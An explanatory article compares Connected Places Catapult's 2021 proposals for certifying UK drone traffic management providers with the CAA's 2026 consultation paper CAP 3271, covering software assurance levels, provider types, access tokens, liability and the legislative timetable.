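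Some of the companies from the Leicestershire trials took the federated approach further in the United States. ANRA, Collins and Wing were among the providers in a field test by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, between July 2022 and April 2023. The test used the ASTM interoperability standard and also covered priority operations, according to the FAA's *UFT Final Report*. Unmanned Airspace reported that seven drone operators, including Wing and the delivery company Manna, later worked together to detect conflicts between their flights around Dallas, with ANRA as a service provider.

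In 2025 ANRA announced a shared-airspace trial in the UK with the CAA, Wing, Manna and public safety agencies. Unmanned Airspace's *Airspace World 2025* (2025), which reports the announcement, mentions the deployment in Dallas but not the Catapult's framework.

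## How traffic management providers would be tested and certified

In May 2020, UK drone operators generally needed the CAA's authorisation for BVLOS flights, but the companies that checked their flight plans against other traffic did not need its approval to provide that service. Connected Places Catapult wanted rules that would hold these companies accountable and give others reason to trust their services.

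Rules for testing and certifying traffic management providers would have to suit an unusual kind of aviation company. The Catapult compared the computing skills that UTM needs to those behind BBC iPlayer, Facebook and Netflix. Companies like these update their software all the time, whereas aviation regulators are used to approving systems that change slowly.

### The Catapult's 2021 proposals

After the trials, Connected Places Catapult recommended a certification process with stricter requirements for services on which safety depended more. It suggested drawing on two standards from manned aviation, DO-178C for software on board aircraft and DO-278A for ground software used in air traffic management, communications, navigation and surveillance.

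Both standards base the amount of evidence required on the worst harm that a software failure could contribute to. DO-178C has five levels, from Level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to Level E for software whose failure would not affect safety. The developer must meet 71 objectives at Level A, 62 at Level C, 26 at Level D and none at Level E. DO-278A has six levels based on the same principle.

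Some objectives concern how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Suppose a provider's software rejects a flight plan if it overlaps another in all four dimensions: east, north, height and time.

- At Level C, the tests must run every instruction. One test with all four overlaps is enough to run the rejection.
- At Level B, the decision must also come out both ways, which takes two tests.
- At Level A, the tests must show that each overlap can change the result on its own. This takes five tests, one with all four overlaps and four with a different overlap missing each time.

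The Catapult did not assign levels to its services. The right level would depend on both what a service's software does and how much operators rely on it. For example, a missed conflict matters less when both pilots can see their drones than when neither can.

This kind of evidence applies to one version of the software. After a change, the developer has to work out which parts it could affect and verify them again. The Catapult expected cloud-based UTM software to change constantly. A provider that updates weekly would have to repeat some of this work every week, but delaying updates would leave known faults and security weaknesses in place for longer.

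A software update can pass its developer's own tests and still disrupt the exchange of flight plans with a competitor's system. In the trials, the partners checked mostly by hand that their systems worked together. The Catapult said this had been effective but would not scale. It proposed automated tests when a provider joins and routinely afterwards. Ideally, at least one real or simulated provider would run simulated flights around the clock, so that others could test against it without booking a session. After each update, a provider could rerun old tests to see whether anything had stopped working.

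Automated tests cover only the cases someone has written, while the aviation standards also cover how the developer specified and designed the software. The Catapult recommended both but did not explain how to combine them. In particular, it did not say whether a provider that passed the tests could release an update without waiting for the regulator.

Certification would also control access to the network. After approving a provider, the CAA would tell the Open UTM Service which roles that provider could perform. The service would then issue the provider access tokens, which are digital credentials that carry those permissions. For example, a provider might be allowed to plan flights but not to issue airspace restrictions. The tokens would be valid for a limited time, and the CAA could have a provider's privileges removed.

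The Catapult did not specify how long a token should last. If tokens lasted an hour, a provider that the CAA suspended at 10:05 might be able to use its 10:00 token until 11:00, unless other systems also checked for cancelled tokens. Tokens that expired sooner would shorten this delay but make every provider more dependent on the token service.

The approval process would be part of the national "regulatory overlay" on the ASTM standard. The overlay would also cover audits, record keeping and the correction of defects that affect several providers, and would set up airspace where all aircraft had to take part in UTM. The draft standard did not specify when a provider must notify operators about changes to other flights. The Catapult thought regulators should either set a rule for this or examine each provider's approach before authorising it.

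All of this remained a set of recommendations. The partners did not build or try out a certification scheme.

### The CAA's preferred legal route

The CAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Traffic Management Certification Consultation* (2026), or CAP 3271, is the third paper in the UTM consultation, alongside the policy concept and the concept of operations. The CAA dated it May 2026, and the CAA's consultation page gives 5 June as the opening date and 28 August as the closing date. The paper considers four options:

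- **Option 1a:** write a new regulation for UTM providers that refers to existing requirements where they fit.
- **Option 1b:** amend UK Regulation (EU) 2017/373, the UK version of an EU law on air traffic management and air navigation services.
- **Option 2:** change only the guidance that accompanies that regulation.
- **Option 3:** do nothing.

The CAA prefers option 1b. Its airspace strategy treats UTM as a subset of air traffic management, so the CAA wants UTM providers to meet an "equivalent and proportionate" safety standard to existing air traffic providers. It concluded that new guidance would not work unless the underlying requirements also changed. Doing nothing would confine UTM providers to tests and trials.

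The choice also affects competition. Under option 1b, an air navigation service provider such as NATS could add drone services to its existing certificate by complying with an additional annex, while a new company would have to apply for a new certificate. The CAA asks whether existing providers should be eligible and what safeguards would be needed if they were.

The CAA dismisses foreign certification models in one sentence, without naming any. It cites the UK's ambition to integrate drones into its airspace and a lack of available detail about the foreign processes. The obvious comparison is the EU's U-space regulation, (EU) 2021/664, a separate law closer to option 1a. It requires certificates for companies that provide U-space services in airspace that member states have designated for them. The CAA's first reason is somewhat convincing in this case, because it eventually wants drones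 to fly outside special areas. The second is less convincing, since the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published detailed compliance guidance in 2022.

The CAA's policy concept says that UTM will need some recognition of EASA's work, and potentially alignment with it, so that systems can work together internationally. CAP 3271 does not propose to recognise EU certificates, so a provider working in both the UK and the EU might have to go through two approval processes.

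### Who would need a certificate

Under CAP 3271, a company would need a certificate to offer any of three "mandatory" services. Flight authorisation covers flight planning, strategic deconfliction and airspace restrictions. Geo-consciousness means monitoring a drone and warning its operator when the drone approaches or crosses the boundary of its permitted airspace. Conflict management provides information about nearby aircraft during the flight, and can include instructions to keep aircraft apart.

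The first two closely match services in the Catapult's trials. Conflict management goes further because it covers separating a drone from all known aircraft, including manned ones.

The CAA divides traffic management providers into types A1 and A2, and data providers into B1 and B2.

| Type | Service | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Fully automated traffic management | A person may supervise a safety function ("human over the loop") |
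| A2 | Traffic management by trained, licensed staff | Controllers or flight information officers take part directly ("human in the loop") |
| B1 | Data sent to an operator's or provider's software | Software receives the data |
| B2 | Data sent to a remote pilot or to a type A2 provider's staff | A person receives the data |

Type A1 is closest to the automated service the Catapult designed, but the rules for its staff are less settled than those for type A2. Controllers at a type A2 provider would need the usual licences and medical certificates. Their employer would have to manage fatigue, stress and working hours, as in conventional air traffic control. The CAA has not decided what to require of someone who supervises an automated system. It suggests the role may need a licence, and one option it offers is to apply the rules on fatigue and similar risks to anyone with a safety function.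 It also wants to extend the criminal law on drink and drugs in aviation to more safety staff.

Data providers, which the CAA calls UDSPs, would need certificates if flights depended on their data for safety or if operators relied on it to reduce risk in their safety assessments. A traffic management provider that passed on a UDSP's weather data unchanged would not have to become a data provider. If it combined the data with readings from its own sensors, it might have to meet additional requirements. A data provider that made operational decisions about a flight would become a traffic management provider.

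The Catapult's trials left out outside data suppliers, mainly for lack of standardised or approved services. The Catapult thought uncertainty about which suppliers needed approval had probably kept companies out of the market. The CAA would now prefer to address this with a new annex and a dedicated certificate for data providers. It also considered a temporary declaration scheme, which would recognise providers sooner but make them comply with two successive sets of rules.

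### What providers would have to show

Regulation 2017/373 consists largely of annexes for different services. The CAA went through them and proposed which to apply, change or leave out.

| Annex | UTM providers | Data providers |
|---|---|---|
| III: management, security and finance | Applies, except the part for non-traffic services | Applies |
| IV: air traffic services | Applies, with changes | Does not apply |
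| V: weather services | Does not apply | Selected parts, amended |
| VI: aeronautical information | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| VII: data services | Does not apply | Selected parts, amended |
| VIII: communications, navigation and surveillance | Applies, with changes | Applies, with changes |
| IX: traffic flow management | One section, amended | Does not apply |
| X: airspace management | Does not apply, but some articles could form the basis of new rules | Does not apply |
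| XIII: training of technical staff | Applies | Applies |

The paper is sometimes inconsistent. For Annex X, it marks one requirement as applicable in a table but then says that applying it would be inappropriate and disproportionate.

The paper's stated aims include defining requirements for providers' software, but it names no software assurance standard. It relies on the existing rules for changes to a "functional system", which covers people, procedures and equipment, including software. A traffic management provider would notify the CAA of a planned change, assess the hazards and show that the risk met explicit, verifiable criteria. It would also coordinate with any other providers affected. A data provider would make a narrower assessment, showing that the changed system still met its requirements, including when part of it failed, and setting out how to monitor it in service.

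A new version of the conflict-checking software would presumably count as such a change. CAP 3271 does not discuss how often cloud software changes, or whether minor updates could follow a faster process. Under the existing rules, the CAA approves a provider's procedures for managing changes, so future guidance could let automated tests serve as evidence for routine updates made under an approved procedure.

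Providers would need a system for assessing security risks, detecting and recovering from breaches, and protecting data against cyber threats. In 2020 the Catapult referred to general information security standards, including ISO/IEC 27001, but CAP 3271 does not specify one. Providers would also have to show that they were financially sound, undergo independent financial audits and carry insurance.

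Each UTM provider would also have to demonstrate that it had a DSS (shared index) function, which would be a new requirement in the regulation. The CAA calls this a "vital necessity" for reducing the risk of collisions between drones. It does not say whether a provider must host its own copy of the index or could use someone else's. The Catapult had suggested approving each copy along with the provider that hosts it.

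CAP 3271 sets no test of whether a provider can exchange flight plans reliably with its competitors, and a provider with a DSS function may still be unable to do so. The CAA's concept of operations describes a programme of trials to check interoperability and data assurance, but the results are meant to inform future policy and standards and would not replace an entry test for each company.

The main concession to smaller providers is the limited certificate, which the regulation already offers to some air traffic and navigation providers. Holders would not have to produce the business and performance plans that a full certificate requires. But eligibility currently depends on the type or volume of traffic a provider serves, or on its turnover. The Catapult's idea of proportionality depended instead on what could happen if the service failed, and a company's size is not a reliable guide to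 that.

### The proposals compared

None of the measures in this table is yet law for UTM providers.

| Issue | Catapult, 2021 | CAP 3271, 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | A process for UTM services and architecture | Certificates under Regulation 2017/373 | Proposed |
| Proportionality | Requirements scale with safety criticality | Limited certificates and selective use of annexes | Proposed, on a different basis |
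| Software standards | Draw on DO-178C and DO-278A | Safety assessment of changes, with no named software standard | Left open |
| Automated testing | At entry and continuously | No provision | Absent |
| Withdrawal of access | Expiring tokens and removal of privileges | The CAA can revoke a certificate, but there is no token system | Revocation proposed, tokens absent |
| Data providers | A policy on official sources and approval | Certificates for types B1 and B2 | Proposed, with the legal form left open |
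| Liability | Research into responsibility for shared data | Liability and insurance cover | Cover proposed, responsibility for shared data left open |

CAP 3271 does not cite the Catapult. The CAA says it based the proposals on discussions with potential UTM providers, its own technical knowledge and its regulatory vision. Both organisations wanted certification. The Catapult would have added national rules to an international industry standard, whereas the CAA adapts the law on conventional air traffic services to drones and leaves the choice of technical standards for later.

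The difference matters when a provider becomes unsafe, because revoking its certificate ends its legal right to operate but does not disconnect its software from its competitors' systems. The Catapult's tokens would have linked disconnection to revocation. The CAA could still add such a mechanism through later guidance or the rules for the DSS.

There is a similar gap over liability. If a data company supplied an incorrect obstacle height, a UTM provider used it to approve a route and a drone hit a crane, insurance would make it more likely that there was money to pay a claim, but it would not determine which company was responsible. The Catapult had raised the problem of others using shared data for safety-critical decisions. CAP 3271 lists civil and criminal liability among the matters it aims to define, but does not say how to divide responsibility in such a case.

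### Responses, costs and timetable

The CAA described the consultation documents as its "initial thoughts". It has promised to publish a reply that summarises the feedback and sets out its final policy positions. Neither that reply nor individual responses to CAP 3271 appear to be public yet, so it is too early to say how much opposition the proposals face.

The British Gliding Association raises one likely objection in *Aviation consultation responses* (2026), a collection of replies to the Law Commission's separate work on aviation autonomy. It asks that new legislation should not add obligations for manned aviation, particularly in uncontrolled airspace. It offers no view on certification, which it considers outside its expertise. Its concern is more relevant to the Catapult's overlay, which would have required all aircraft in certain airspace to take part in UTM, than to the certification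 of providers.

Cost could be a bigger issue for the providers. CAP 3271 repeatedly calls the existing requirements proportionate, but does not estimate what meeting them would cost a UTM company. The CAA asks respondents whether any part of the framework would be too burdensome, and plans to consult separately on its charges. The Catapult had warned that high costs would hold back the drone industry, because providers would pass them on to operators. It wanted fees to stay low until there were more companies to share them.

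The CAA's policy concept schedules the legislation for 2028 and is to serve as guidance for providers until then. The CAA must first settle its recommendations and send them to the Department for Transport, which would decide whether to put them into a statutory instrument. A Civil Aviation Bill before Parliament could instead let the CAA make some of the changes itself. The CAA will consult later on the detailed guidance, including acceptable ways to comply.

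This leaves little time, because the CAA wants certification to help make BVLOS flights routine by 2028, the year the law is due to change. Providers could prepare their evidence in advance, but they will not know exactly what it must contain until the guidance is ready.
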